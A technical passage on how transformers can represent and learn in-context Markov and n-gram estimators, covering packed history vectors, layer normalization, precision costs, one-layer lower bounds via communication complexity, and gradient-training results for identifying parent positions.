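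The theorem does not rule out remedies other than normalization. For a query history u and a key history v, the score 2⟨u, v⟩ − ‖v‖² also peaks at v = u. In the example, this score is 10 at the matches and 8 at position 8. But a feedforward layer would have to supply the squared length, and its output is piecewise linear. With two symbols, histories that fall on the same linear piece lie on a straight line, and those in the middle cannot score higher than all the others. The number of pieces, and therefore of units in the layer, would have to grow exponentially with k.

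### Getting unit length out of layer normalization

Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation, which can erase the difference between two histories. For example, (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and (4, 0) has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so both become (1, −1).

The proofs therefore first append the negated vector. The vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, −3, −1), which has mean zero and standard deviation √5. Layer normalization turns its first two entries into 1.342 and 0.447, and dividing by √2 gives (0.949, 0.316), which has length 1. If the original vector has d entries, the divisor is √d. In the appendix of Rajaraman and colleagues, both halves pass through the feedforward layer, which would set the negated half to zero, so the linear map at the end of that layer has to create the negated copy instead.

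The trick also requires the normalization to receive only the history vector, so the proof rearranges the transformer layer. The standard layer that Rajaraman and colleagues trained normalizes once before the attention head and again before the feedforward layer. Their proof drops the first normalization and moves the second to after the feedforward layer. The feedforward layer can then pick out the history vector, the normalization scales only that vector, and the residual connection adds the result to what the position already holds.

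In the standard order, normalization would divide the whole vector by its length. Suppose each position holds its own token and both history vectors, unscaled. Positions 3 and 6 have the same shifted history, (3, 1), but their own tokens differ, and so do their first-layer vectors, (0, 4) and (1, 3). The whole vectors then have lengths of about 5.2 and 4.6, so the two true matches would get different scores, and a sharp softmax would not weight them equally. Rajaraman and colleagues state that their theorem also holds for the standard layer, but they write out the proof only for the rearranged one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* describes a different placement for its own two-layer designs, normalizing the queries and keys inside the last attention layer, just before the dot product.

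Positions near the start of the sequence can produce false matches because they have fewer than k predecessors. Position 2, for example, has only one predecessor, a 0, and at unit length its shifted history is (1, 0), the same as for the history 0 0. To exclude these matches, the proof stores a number at each position that shows whether it has k predecessors. At order 2, this number is 3 at position 2 and 7.5 from position 3 on. An extra term in the score favours positions with the higher number. (For any order k, the full value is 3(3ᵏ + 1)/4, not 3^(k+1)/5 as in the printed proof, but the method works with either.) The variant that normalizes queries and keys doesn't store this number, so a few early positions can count as matches, but their influence fades as the sequence grows.

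### What the packing costs

With separate slots, a near miss always scores one full unit below a match. In a packed vector the gap shrinks as the order grows. With two symbols, the hardest pair to tell apart is a history of k zeros and a history of k − 1 zeros followed by a 1. Let W = 1 + 3 + … + 3^(k−1) = (3ᵏ − 1)/2 be the sum of the weights. The two vectors are (W, 0) and (W − 1, 1), and the tangent of the angle θ between them is 1/(W − 1). For large W, the gap between their scores is

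1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2 ≈ 1/(2W²) ≈ 2/9ᵏ.

Each additional token makes the gap about nine times smaller. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for any number of tokens k. Their Lemma C.1 shows that the unit vectors of different histories are at least 3^(−k) apart, so by the identity above, their scores differ by at least ½ × 9^(−k).

The attention scale κ, the factor that multiplies the scores, has to make up for this. In the k-head design, where the gap is 1, a scale of log(T/(εN)) was enough to limit the non-matching positions to a share ε of the attention. Here that figure has to be divided by the gap. For 1,000 tokens, a single match and an error of 1/T, the scale grows as follows if all the other positions are nearest misses:

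| Order k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap, powers of 3 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.0035 | 0.00033 | 0.000000047 |
| Scale with powers of 3 | 14 | 270 | 4,000 | 42,000 | 300 million |
| Scale with powers of 2 | 14 | 130 | 1,000 | 5,400 | 1.8 million |
| Scale with separate slots | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Nearest misses are common in some sources. If a source produces long runs of 0s and the sequence has just ended such a run with a 1, then most positions inside earlier long runs are nearest misses. Their most recent token is 0 instead of 1, so the tokens that followed them may predict the next token poorly.

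Powers of 2 would also identify every history, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them to explain the idea before switching to powers of 3 for the proof. Powers of 3 make the lemma easy to prove because a mismatch at one place far outweighs any combination of mismatches at newer places. But they leave some code values unused. Powers of 2 space the histories evenly between (W, 0) and (0, W), so the smallest score gap shrinks by a factor of about four per token instead of nine.

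No other choice of weights can do much better than powers of 2. With two symbols, the 2ᵏ unit vectors all lie on a quarter circle, so some pair is at most 90/(2ᵏ − 1) degrees apart. The smallest score gap must therefore shrink at least as fast as a constant times 4^(−k). At high orders, powers of 2 come within a factor of about 2.5 of that limit. A larger vocabulary does not help, because some histories still use only two of its tokens.

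Because the largest weight is on the oldest token, a head with too small a κ fails to distinguish histories that differ only in the newest token, whereas ordinary smoothing drops the oldest token first. The three-layer design would also work with the largest weight on the newest token, as in Zhang and colleagues' code. A head that is not sharp enough would then fall back on something closer to a shorter context.

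### Is the size really constant?

A large κ also magnifies rounding errors. To keep the error in the final scores below 1/T, the dot product has to be accurate to about 1/(κT). With 1,000 tokens and order 8, that takes about 38 bits with powers of 3 and 31 with powers of 2, compared with about 14 for the k-head design at the same error. In general, the number of bits is about log T plus a multiple of k. That is also enough for the first layer, because the constant C that excludes older tokens only has to grow like log T plus a multiple of k.

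Rajaraman and colleagues give the same figure, saying that on the order of log T + k bits per parameter should suffice for an error of order 1/T, since no weight exceeds exp(k). The weights are indeed exponential in k, though the base is closer to 3 than to e. They state this as a remark rather than a theorem, and their proof does not bound the rounding error, but the calculation above supports it.

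Ordinary number formats are precise enough only for small orders. In 32-bit floating point, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. With powers of 3, the score of the nearest miss therefore rounds to exactly 1 from order 9 on, so no attention scale can separate it from a match. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, this happens at order 4.

A better code could use fewer bits, but the number would still grow with k. There are Sᵏ histories, so identifying one takes k log₂ S bits. A vector with S entries of p bits each can hold at most Sp bits, so for fixed S the entries need more precision as k grows. With two symbols, each of the two entries needs at least k/2 bits.

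The phrase "constant depth" in the title of Rajaraman and colleagues' paper is a fair description. The number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors do not depend on k. "Constant size" would be fair only if we counted numbers and ignored how many digits each one has. By that measure, a single real number could store a sequence of any length, so the comparison has to include precision. To store a longer history, the packed design uses more digits where the k-head design uses longer vectors.

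The parameter count also depends on the sequence length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives it as 15(3 + 6S)² + (S + T)(3 + 6S) for the three-layer design. With two symbols (S = 2) and 1,000 tokens (T = 1,000), the total is 18,405 parameters, and 15,030 of them come from the term that contains T. Most of these are positional parameters, and the construction sets the ones for distances beyond k to zero.

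## Two layers suffice for every order, and one does not

The three-layer design uses its first two layers to compute two history vectors, one for the k tokens ending at each position and one for the k tokens before that position. Both vectors are weighted sums of the original embeddings and neither depends on the other, so a transformer can compute them at the same time.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* does this in its Theorem 2 with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. One first-layer head covers distances 0 to k − 1, and the other covers distances 1 to k. The second layer then compares the two resulting vectors as the third layer did before. Each position needs 6S + 3 entries, with S each for its own token, the two history vectors, their unit-length versions and the output, and three for positional information. With two symbols, that makes 15 entries at any order.

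### Computing one history vector from the other

Theorem 3 of the same paper also removes the extra head, leaving two layers with one head each. The remaining first-layer head covers distances 1 to k and gives the shifted history v. The feedforward layer must compute the other vector, u, from v and the current token.

This is possible because the two windows share k − 1 tokens. To get from v to u, the feedforward layer drops the oldest token, triples the weights of the rest, and adds the current token with weight 1. The weights triple because each remaining token is now one place further from the newest token. Suppose the order is 2, the previous two tokens are 0 1, and the current token is 0. The shifted history is (3, 1). Dropping the oldest token leaves (0, 1), tripling gives (0, 3), and adding the current 0 gives (1, 3), which is the code for 1 0.

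The difficulty lies in finding the oldest token, because the vector lists weights by symbol and not by age. The powers of 3 make it easy. The oldest token has weight 3^(k−1), and the total weight is C = (3ᵏ − 1)/2, so its share is

3^(k−1) / C = (2/3) × 3ᵏ / (3ᵏ − 1).

This is 3/4 at order 2 and about 0.69 at order 3, and it is always above 2/3, so all the other tokens together have less than 1/3. After the softmax divides the weights by C, the entry for the oldest token's symbol is therefore above 2/3, and every other entry is below 1/3.

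The feedforward layer subtracts a threshold from each entry and sets negative results to zero, so only the oldest token's entry survives. The paper uses the combined share of the other tokens, (3^(k−1) − 1)/(2C), as its threshold, but anything from 1/3 to 2/3 would work. Layer normalization then scales the surviving entry to 1. Call the resulting one-hot vector o, and the current token's one-hot vector x. The unshifted history is

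u = 3v − (3ᵏ/C) o + (1/C) x.

The paper's appendix prints the factor on v as 3/C. The softmax has already divided v by C, so the factor should be 3.

At order 2, C is 4, the threshold is 0.25 and 3ᵏ/C is 2.25. On the usual example sequence, 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, the calculation at positions 6 and 8 goes as follows:

| Step | Position 6 (token 0) | Position 8 (token 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The two tokens before it | 0 1 | 0 0 |
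| Shifted history v | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |
| Subtract the threshold | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) |
| Remove negatives, scale to length 1: o | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3v | (2.25, 0.75) | (3, 0) |
| Subtract 2.25 × o | (0, 0.75) | (0.75, 0) |
| Add 0.25 × x: u | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| The last two tokens, for comparison | 1 0 | 0 1 |

The last position's u, (0.75, 0.25), equals the v at position 6 because position 6 follows an earlier occurrence of 0 1. Once the vectors are scaled to unit length, the second attention layer gives this pair the top score.

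Powers of 3 isolate the oldest token better than powers of 2 do, although powers of 2 were better for matching. With powers of 2, the oldest token's share exceeds the combined share of the others by only 1/(2ᵏ − 1), which is about 0.004 at order 8. With powers of 3, the difference stays above 1/3 at every order.

### How much feedforward machinery this takes

The proof puts three feedforward sublayers between the two attention layers. Each consists of a linear map, a ReLU, layer normalization and a residual connection. One sublayer isolates the oldest token, another computes and scales u, and another scales v. If the last attention layer normalizes its queries and keys, two sublayers are enough.

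A single standard feedforward layer would also do in that case. For each entry of v, it can compute

3 × max(v − 1/3, 0) − 3 × max(v − 2/3, 0),

which is 0 for entries below 1/3 and exactly 1 for entries above 2/3. This yields o without any normalization, and the layer's second linear map can carry out the subtraction and addition. The layer needs 4S hidden units: 2S for this formula and 2S to pass v and the current token through. So the result does not depend on an unusual stack of sublayers, provided the queries and keys have unit length.

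The calculation would be unnecessary if there were a blank token in the next position. The shifted history at the blank would cover exactly the last k tokens, so it could serve as the query, with a positional penalty to stop the blank from matching itself. But a language model predicts the next token at every position in one pass, so it would need a separate blank for each prediction.

Theorem 3 also relies on the parents being adjacent. With parents at offsets 2 and 4, the two history vectors share no positions, so nothing can be reused. The two heads of Theorem 2 handle this case, with one head for each vector. A transformer with a single head can still treat the source as an ordinary fourth-order one, but it then has fewer observations of each context.

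All these designs fix the parents' offsets in the weights. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes recent work on dependencies that change at random from one prompt to the next. Two layers still suffice in that setting, because a two-layer transformer can average the predictions of the possible dependency structures, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt.

### What the parameter count shows

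*What One Cannot, Two Can* compares its design with the k-head design of Nichani and colleagues and the three-layer design of Rajaraman and colleagues. For two symbols and 1,000 tokens, its formulas give:

| Design | Parameters | Order 3 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, k heads | (k + (k + 1)²)(S + T)² + T(S + T) | 20 million | 90 million |
| 3 layers, 1 head | 15(6S + 3)² + (S + T)(6S + 3) | 18,405 | 18,405 |
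| 2 layers, 1 head | 9(6S + 3)² + (S + T)(6S + 3) | 17,055 | 17,055 |

The huge parameter counts in the top row come mostly from Nichani and colleagues' tables over pairs of positions, and have little to do with the number of heads. The relative-position version of the k-head design is a fairer comparison. With three square matrices per head, as in the other rows, it has about 16,400 parameters at order 3 and 51,800 at order 8. This makes it slightly smaller than the two-layer, single-head design at order 3, and larger only at higher orders.

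Removing a layer saves 1,350 parameters in this example, about 7 per cent. Counted the same way, the two-head design of Theorem 2 has 17,505 parameters, so removing the second head saves only 450. Because this saving is small, Theorem 3 is interesting mainly for showing what a single head can do.

The two-layer design with three feedforward sublayers also takes as many steps as the three-layer design. Both have five, since the three-layer design alternates three attention steps with two feedforward steps. The two-layer design replaces one attention step with a feedforward step, so it is shallower only if depth is measured by counting attention layers.

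The parameter counts also leave out precision, and the two-layer design needs about as many bits per parameter as the three-layer one. The current token enters u with weight 1/C, about 0.0003 at order 8, and its contribution must not be lost to rounding when much larger numbers are subtracted.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first attention layer, a position's score can depend on its own token, its place in the sequence and the query. It cannot depend on the preceding token, because no head has yet copied information about that token to the position. A single layer therefore has no direct way to favour the tokens that followed a particular context. The feedforward layer that follows cannot make up for this, because it receives only the weighted averages, not the individual tokens.

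Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this observation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They show that a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits of precision can do this for sequences of length n only if hmp is at least a constant times n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads and vector entries and about log n bits of precision.

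The proof uses a communication game called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ to f_k (k is unrelated to the Markov order here). Bob has an index i and must determine fᵢ from a single message from Alice. Her message must have at least k bits. If it had fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at an index where they differ.

A one-layer transformer would give the players a way to communicate. They form the sequence

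e₁, f₁, e₂, f₂, …, e_k, f_k, ?

where Bob chooses the e's: a question mark at his index i and 0 everywhere else. The question mark at the end has one earlier occurrence, and the token after it is fᵢ, so the transformer's output tells Bob the answer.

To compute this output, Bob needs to know how Alice's tokens affect each head. A head's output is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights, and both sums split into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can summarize her part of each head with the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of her total weight, which together take m + 1 numbers. Her message is then hmp bits long, up to a constant factor, and it must be at least k bits, which is about n/2. The argument fails with a second layer because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions also contain information about Bob's tokens.

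The same sequences rule out first-order counting. The context "?" has occurred exactly once before, so the conditional 1-gram gives probability 1 to fᵢ. Any one-layer transformer that computes the conditional 1-gram with error below 1/2 would let Bob win the game.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of a different form in their Theorem 6.1. It concerns one-layer transformers with H heads, vectors of d entries and p bits of precision, including those with layer normalization and feedforward layers. If such a transformer computes the "conditional 3-gram" over three symbols to within 1/(3T), then

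2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3.

The name is misleading here, because the proof conditions on only the two preceding tokens, which is order 2. Its sequences have the form 2, a₁, b₁, 2, a₂, b₂, …, 2, 1, where the a's are Alice's bits and the b's are Bob's. The final pair, 2 1, also appears earlier wherever Alice has a 1, and Bob's bit for that position follows it. The estimated probability that the next token is 1 is therefore positive exactly when both players have a 1 in the same position. Deciding this is the set disjointness problem, which takes at least as many bits of communication as each player holds. For higher orders, adding extra 2s before each of Alice's bits gives a similar bound, with roughly T/(k + 1) in place of T/3.

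Rajaraman and colleagues' bound involves the number of heads plus the number of entries, while Sanford and colleagues' involves their product. The improvement comes from letting the players talk back and forth. They first agree on the total weight in each head, and Alice can then add up her contributions from all heads and send a single vector. INDEX is too easy when both players can send messages, since Bob could tell Alice his number and she could reply with one bit, but set disjointness stays hard however the players take turns.

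The weakness of Rajaraman and colleagues' result is its strict error limit. If a context has occurred 100 times, one more or one fewer occurrence of a continuation changes the estimate by 0.01, but random variation alone can put the estimate off by about 0.05. A predictor could therefore miss the limit by a wide margin and still predict well. Sanford and colleagues' sequences avoid this problem because the right answer is 0 or 1.

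Both bounds establish only that a small one-layer transformer must fail on some sequence. They don't measure how badly one layer does on average, and the sequences in the proofs are unlike typical output from a Markov source. The bounds matter mainly for long inputs. At 1,000 tokens and 16 bits, Theorem 6.1 requires only that 2H + d be at least 21, and the two-layer design for three symbols already has vectors of 21 entries. At a million tokens and 32 bits, the requirement rises to more than 10,000.

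More precision alone probably would not make a small one-layer transformer sufficient. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved that one layer with unlimited precision cannot solve two related tasks unless the dimension of its vectors or the size of its feedforward network grows as some power of the input length. Such a theorem has to limit the feedforward network in some way, because attention with unlimited precision can encode the entire sequence in one number, and a large enough feedforward network can compute anything from that number.

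Kozachinskiy's argument seems to carry over to Sanford and colleagues' sequences, although the paper does not discuss induction heads. As Alice's string varies, the transformer must produce every possible pattern of answers to Bob's k questions. A network with few parameters and few operations can produce every pattern only on a small set of questions, however precise its numbers are.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, cites the one-layer bound to explain why its induction heads use more than one layer. But the limit is specific to attention. According to *Learning Source Structure*, a single layer of Mamba, a recurrent sequence model, can implement Laplace smoothing for Markov chains. A recurrent model reads the tokens in order, so it can keep a table of counts and update it at each step.

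### One layer can be enough for a fixed kernel

In both communication proofs, only the sequence contains the answer, so the transformer has to retrieve it from there. With a fixed kernel, the weights can store the answer instead.

A transformer can represent a fixed first-order chain without attention. The last position holds its own token in one-hot form, and the output layer can store the kernel as a matrix that maps the token to its row of transition probabilities. *What One Cannot, Two Can* cites earlier studies of how one-layer, single-head transformers learn such a chain.

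At higher orders, one head can collect the last k tokens in a history vector that is different for every history. The feedforward layer then works as a lookup table. With two symbols, the vector's first entry takes 2ᵏ values, and a piecewise linear function with a bend at each value can assign any probability to each one. This takes about 2ᵏ hidden units, or 256 at order 8. With a larger vocabulary of S symbols, a linear map can first reduce the history vector to a single number that still distinguishes all the histories, and the layer then needs about Sᵏ units.

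The size of this design does not depend on the sequence length, so it does not conflict with the lower bounds, but it grows exponentially with the order because the weights must store the entire kernel. The in-context designs avoid this growth by leaving the information in the sequence and looking up only the row they need.

### The designs side by side

The in-context designs described so far compute the conditional k-gram without smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues add smoothing with a start token in the design with k copying heads. The start token's vector gives equal weight to every symbol, and its score exceeds that of a full match by log(αS), where α is the parameter of the Dirichlet prior. As the softmax becomes sharper, the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal formula for independent rows.

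With two symbols and α = 1, the start token has the same weight as two full matches and adds one imaginary occurrence of each symbol. At order 3, where the example sequence contains no full match, a sharp head now gives nearly all its weight to the start token and assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol, instead of predicting the symbol 0 with near certainty.

In the table, "exists" marks a representation result. Where the heads column has two numbers, they are for the first and second layers.

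| Design | Layers | Heads per layer | Layer normalization | Vector length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head, order 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | no | 3S + 2 | exists |
| k copying heads | 2 | k, 1 | no | (k + 2)S + k + 1 | exists |
| k copying heads, parents anywhere | 2 | k, 1 | no | (k + 1)(S + T) after layer 1 | exists |
| Doubling | 1 + ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ | 1 | no | at most 2k(S + 1) + S | exists, with the corrected layer count |
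| Packed history, three layers | 3 | 1 | yes | 6S + 3 | exists |
| Packed history, two heads | 2 | 2, 1 | yes | 6S + 3 | exists |
| Packed history, one head | 2 | 1, 1 | yes | 6S + 3 | exists |
| Attention-only, first layer attending by position alone | 2 | k − 3 or fewer, 1 | no | any | cannot form a k-th order induction head |
| One layer, kernel estimated in context | 1 | any | yes or no | any | impossible unless heads, vector length or precision grow with T |
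| One layer, fixed kernel | 1 | 1 | no | a small multiple of S | exists, with about Sᵏ feedforward units |

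## The training signal for one parent, and why several parents break it

All the designs so far use weights worked out by hand. The proofs that training finds such weights build on a theorem by Nichani and colleagues (ICML 2024), which covers sources where each token has at most one parent. The first layer starts with equal attention on every position it can reach, so it contains no information about where the parents are. Gradient descent then moves almost all of this attention to the parents.

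### The task and the reduced model

For each sequence, the task draws a new kernel π from a prior. A position with a parent gets its token from the row of π for the parent's token. A position without one gets its token from the stationary distribution μ, the long-run token frequencies under π. The exception is the last token, which is uniformly random. It is the parent of the token to be predicted, so each row of π generates that token equally often. Chen and colleagues later dropped this exception.

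Nichani and colleagues first trained full two-layer disentangled transformers with one head per layer. Almost all the weights stayed small, apart from three blocks, and the theorem concerns a reduced model that has only these blocks. The first, A⁽¹⁾, is a table with one score for each pair of positions. The softmax of its row i gives the first-layer attention of position i. The second, A⁽²⁾, is an S × S matrix that compares the last token with the tokens that the first layer has copied. The third passes the result to the output and stays fixed. The prediction is

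Xᵀ softmax(softmax(A⁽¹⁾) X A⁽²⁾ᵀ x),

where the rows of X are the one-hot tokens, x is the last token, and the inner softmax works row by row and leaves out later positions.

Training starts with A⁽¹⁾ at zero and A⁽²⁾ equal to the identity matrix times a tiny number β₀. The matching step therefore has the right form from the beginning but is too weak. Training still has to find the position of each parent. The first stage trains only A⁽¹⁾, and the second trains only A⁽²⁾.

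The theorem makes four assumptions about the prior, with γ a fixed positive number:

- Every transition has a probability above γ/S.
- The rows of the kernel differ from μ, with squared distances that add up to at least γ²/S. If all rows were equal to μ, the parent would carry no information.
- Relabelling the tokens does not change the prior.
- Each entry of the kernel averages 1/S over the prior.

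At least a fraction γ of the positions must also have a parent. Nichani and colleagues note that kernels with independent Dirichlet rows meet the conditions on the prior with probability 0.99 for a suitable γ. The theorem requires every kernel to meet the first two conditions, so the Dirichlet prior in their experiments does not strictly satisfy its assumptions.

### Why the parent gets the largest gradient

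Because β₀ is tiny, the second layer at first gives nearly the same weight to every position, and the model predicts each token with probability close to its overall frequency. Suppose position i attends slightly more to position j. In sequences where the token at j equals the last token, the second layer then gives more weight to position i, which raises the predicted probability of the token at i. This lowers the loss if the token at i tends to follow the last token.

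To turn this into a formula, Nichani and colleagues replace the second softmax by its linear approximation and average over kernels and sequences. Each pair of positions then has the score

g(i, j) = average of π(sᵢ | sⱼ)/μ(sᵢ) − 1,

where sᵢ is the token at position i. The ratio compares how likely i's token would be if j were its parent with how common that token is overall. If aⱼ is the current attention of position i on position j, then a gradient step changes the entry for j in proportion to

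aⱼ × (g(i, j) − Σₘ aₘ g(i, m)).

Positions with above-average scores gain, and the others lose.

If j is the parent of i, the pair of tokens (s, s′) occurs with probability μ(s)π(s′ | s), and for a given kernel the score becomes

Σ μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) − 1,

summed over all pairs of tokens. This is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between a token and its parent. For any two variables, that quantity is the sum of P(y, z)²/(P(y)P(z)) minus 1, and it is zero when they are independent.

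For any other earlier position j, each term in the score is a product of two factors, and a product is never more than half the sum of the squares. Applied to every term, this gives

g(i, j) ≤ ½ I(sᵢ; parent of i) + ½ I(sᵢ; sⱼ),

where I is the chi-squared mutual information. The data processing inequality now limits the second half. It states that if one variable affects another only through a third, it cannot have more information about the second than the third has. With a single parent, an earlier token sⱼ has no connection to sᵢ except through that parent, so I(sᵢ; sⱼ) is at most I(sᵢ; parent of i). In fact it is strictly smaller. Since every transition has a probability above γ/S, each further step through the graph loses at least a share γ of the information. The parent's score therefore exceeds every other score by at least γ³/(2S).

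The case j = i needs a separate argument, because position i can attend to itself and no token has more information about sᵢ than sᵢ does. The score is then the sum of the probabilities π(s | s) of repeating a token, minus 1. The fourth assumption makes this score average to zero.

A prior over two symbols shows why that assumption matters. Suppose half of the kernels repeat the previous token with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Each token's parent is the one just before it, and the scores are:

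| Kernel | Itself | 1 back (parent) | 2 back | 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Repeats with probability 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.13 |

On average, the parent scores higher by 0.23, though the guaranteed margin is only about 0.016 because γ can be at most about 0.4 here. But if every kernel were of the first kind, each position's own token would score 0.6, and the gradient would favour it over the parent.

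Once the parent receives the most attention, its lead reinforces itself, because each update contains the current attention as a factor. Attention on the parent keeps rising until it is close to 1. A position without a parent has a score of zero everywhere, so its attention stays spread out. Nichani and colleagues point out that this imitates a simple procedure for recovering the graph, which chooses for each position the earlier position with the highest mutual information, or none if all the mutual information values are zero. This procedure is a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm, a 1968 method for fitting trees to data.

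### What the theorem guarantees

Because the prior is symmetric, A⁽²⁾ has only one number left to learn in the second stage, the sharpness β. Training increases β until it is of order log T_eff. The effective length T_eff is the sequence length T divided by the largest number of leaves in any one tree of the graph, where a leaf is a position with no children. An ordinary Markov chain has one leaf, so T_eff = T. If nearly all positions had the first token as their parent, T_eff would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful, which is reasonable because such a sequence would contain samples from only one row of the kernel.

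Theorem 1 states that, if T_eff is large enough compared with S and 1/γ, there are learning rates and training times for which

loss − L* ≤ C log T / T_eff^(cγ),

where c and C do not depend on the sequence length and L* is the loss of a predictor that knows the kernel. At every position with a parent, the first layer puts at least 1 − O(1/T) of its attention on that parent. A second theorem extends the result to kernels unlike those in training. For any kernel with all transitions above γ/S, the prediction error has the same bound with probability at least 0.99. The model can handle such kernels because it has learned where to look and how to count, and neither depends on the particular kernel.

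The bound on the loss shrinks extremely slowly as sequences get longer. The exponent in the appendix is γ/24, which is 1/60 for γ = 0.4, so halving the bound would take sequences about 10¹⁸ times as long, ignoring logarithms. This is mainly because the proof follows β only until e^β is about T_eff^(1/12). Ignoring constants, a match at that point has only about three times the weight of a non-match, even with a million tokens. Further training, which the proof does not cover, would probably sharpen the softmax.

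The first stage is also slow, because the gradient contains the factors β₀ and 1/T, and the parent's initial attention may be as small as 1/T. For a Markov chain, the theorem requires β₀ to be at most of order T^(−3/2), so the number of steps times the learning rate grows at least like T^3.5 log T.

In experiments, training works much better than these rates imply. Nichani and colleagues trained models on 20 random graphs with three symbols and only 20 tokens per sequence, and the average attention on the parent was 0.84. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of why training goes in the right direction, but its rates are of little use for predicting how long a sequence or a training run must be.

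### Identical heads stay identical

The paper by Nichani and colleagues does not prove convergence for several parents. It gives the construction with k copying heads and reports training experiments on three small graphs with two or three parents. In all three, each head learned one parent per position, much as in the construction.

Nichani and colleagues say that the symmetry between heads makes it difficult to prove more. If two heads are identical and later layers use their outputs in the same way, swapping the heads changes nothing, so the loss has the same gradient for both and gradient descent keeps them identical. With k identical heads, each position stores k copies of the same information, and the matching score is k times the score from one head. The model can then do no more than a single-head model with a sharper second layer.

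The one-parent proof starts with all attention scores at zero, which works with one head but not with several. For the experiments with several parents, Nichani and colleagues therefore initialized the attention weights with small random numbers (standard deviation 0.01), which they state was necessary to break the symmetry. Yüksel and colleagues tested starting the attention weights of all heads at zero, using their source with a fixed kernel. The model learned the most important group of positions and then made no further progress.

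*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) proves a similar fact for a different task, in which one token per sequence carries a signal and the heads average their outputs to recover it. Heads that are equally aligned with the signal stay equally aligned under gradient flow. They can specialize only because of random differences at initialization or random sampling during training. The time before they separate grows with the logarithm of the vector dimension. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 entries, both heads began learning the same part of the signal at about time 1, measured as learning rate times steps, but started to diverge only at about time 10.

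Random initialization therefore breaks exact symmetry in practice, but it is much less convenient for a proof, which has to track tiny random differences between the heads while they all move in nearly the same direction.

The small β₀ that makes the one-parent proof work causes a problem when there are several parents. To first order in β₀, the second layer adds up the effects of the heads, so the gradient for one head does not depend on what the others have learned. If one head has found a parent, nothing discourages the next from finding the same one. Cheng and colleagues call this outcome head collapse. They trained two heads on a graph of ten positions with an objective that rewards every head for attending to positions with high mutual information. Both heads learned the same pattern and recovered only one parent per position. Random initialization would not help with that objective,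 because the best position is the same for every head.

### When the parents carry no signal on their own

Even if the heads separate, scores for single offsets can point them to the wrong tokens. Here is an example that you can work out by hand, though it does not come from any of these papers. Each bit in the source is the XOR of the previous two (1 if they differ, 0 if they are equal), then flipped with probability 0.1. The parents are therefore at offsets 1 and 2.

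It helps to write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, because XOR then becomes multiplication. If yₜ is the bit at position t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ × yₜ₋₂ × eₜ,

where the noise eₜ is −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 otherwise.

In the long run, all four pairs of neighbouring bits are equally common. The bit before a pair (b, c) can be 0 or 1. The XOR rule gives c in exactly one of these cases, so c has probability 0.9 in that case and 0.1 in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so if all pairs are equally common at one step, they are equally common at the next. Because of the noise, every pair can eventually follow every other, so this is the only stationary distribution.

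Now suppose we know yₜ₋₁ but not yₜ₋₂. The unknown bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its product with yₜ₋₁, which is yₜ, is too. The same holds if we know only yₜ₋₂. Each parent alone therefore gives no information about yₜ, and the chi-squared mutual information at offsets 1 and 2 is zero.

For offset 3, apply the rule to yₜ₋₁ as well:

yₜ = (yₜ₋₂ × yₜ₋₃ × eₜ₋₁) × yₜ₋₂ × eₜ = yₜ₋₃ × eₜ₋₁ × eₜ.

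The bit yₜ₋₂ appears twice and cancels. The new bit therefore equals the one three places back unless exactly one of the two noise terms is −1, so they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each of the two matching combinations has probability 0.41 and each of the two mismatching ones 0.09. If the bits were independent, every combination would have probability 0.25. The chi-squared mutual information is

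(0.41² + 0.41² + 0.09² + 0.09²)/0.25 − 1 = 0.4096.

The same method gives the other offsets:

| Offset | 1 (parent) | 2 (parent) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the two bits agree | 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Chi-squared information | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

A rule that scores each offset separately would choose offset 3, which is not a parent. If it could choose two, it would choose 3 and 6, although 6 adds nothing once 3 is known. Predicting from offset 3 gives the right bit 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the true parents, so the mistake would be easy to miss. Choosing offsets one at a time does not help either, because once offset 3 is known, prediction improves only when both parents are added.

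This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the two parents together have a chi-squared information of 0.64 about the next bit, which is more than the 0.41 at offset 3. But the one-parent proof does not apply here, because it needs a single token that carries all the information the past has about the next bit, and in this example that information is split across two tokens.

The example also works when the kernel changes between sequences. Suppose each sequence's flip probability is 0.1 or 0.9, chosen at random, so the transformer has to count in context. The two noise terms still multiply to +1 with probability 0.82 in both cases, so every score in the table stays the same.

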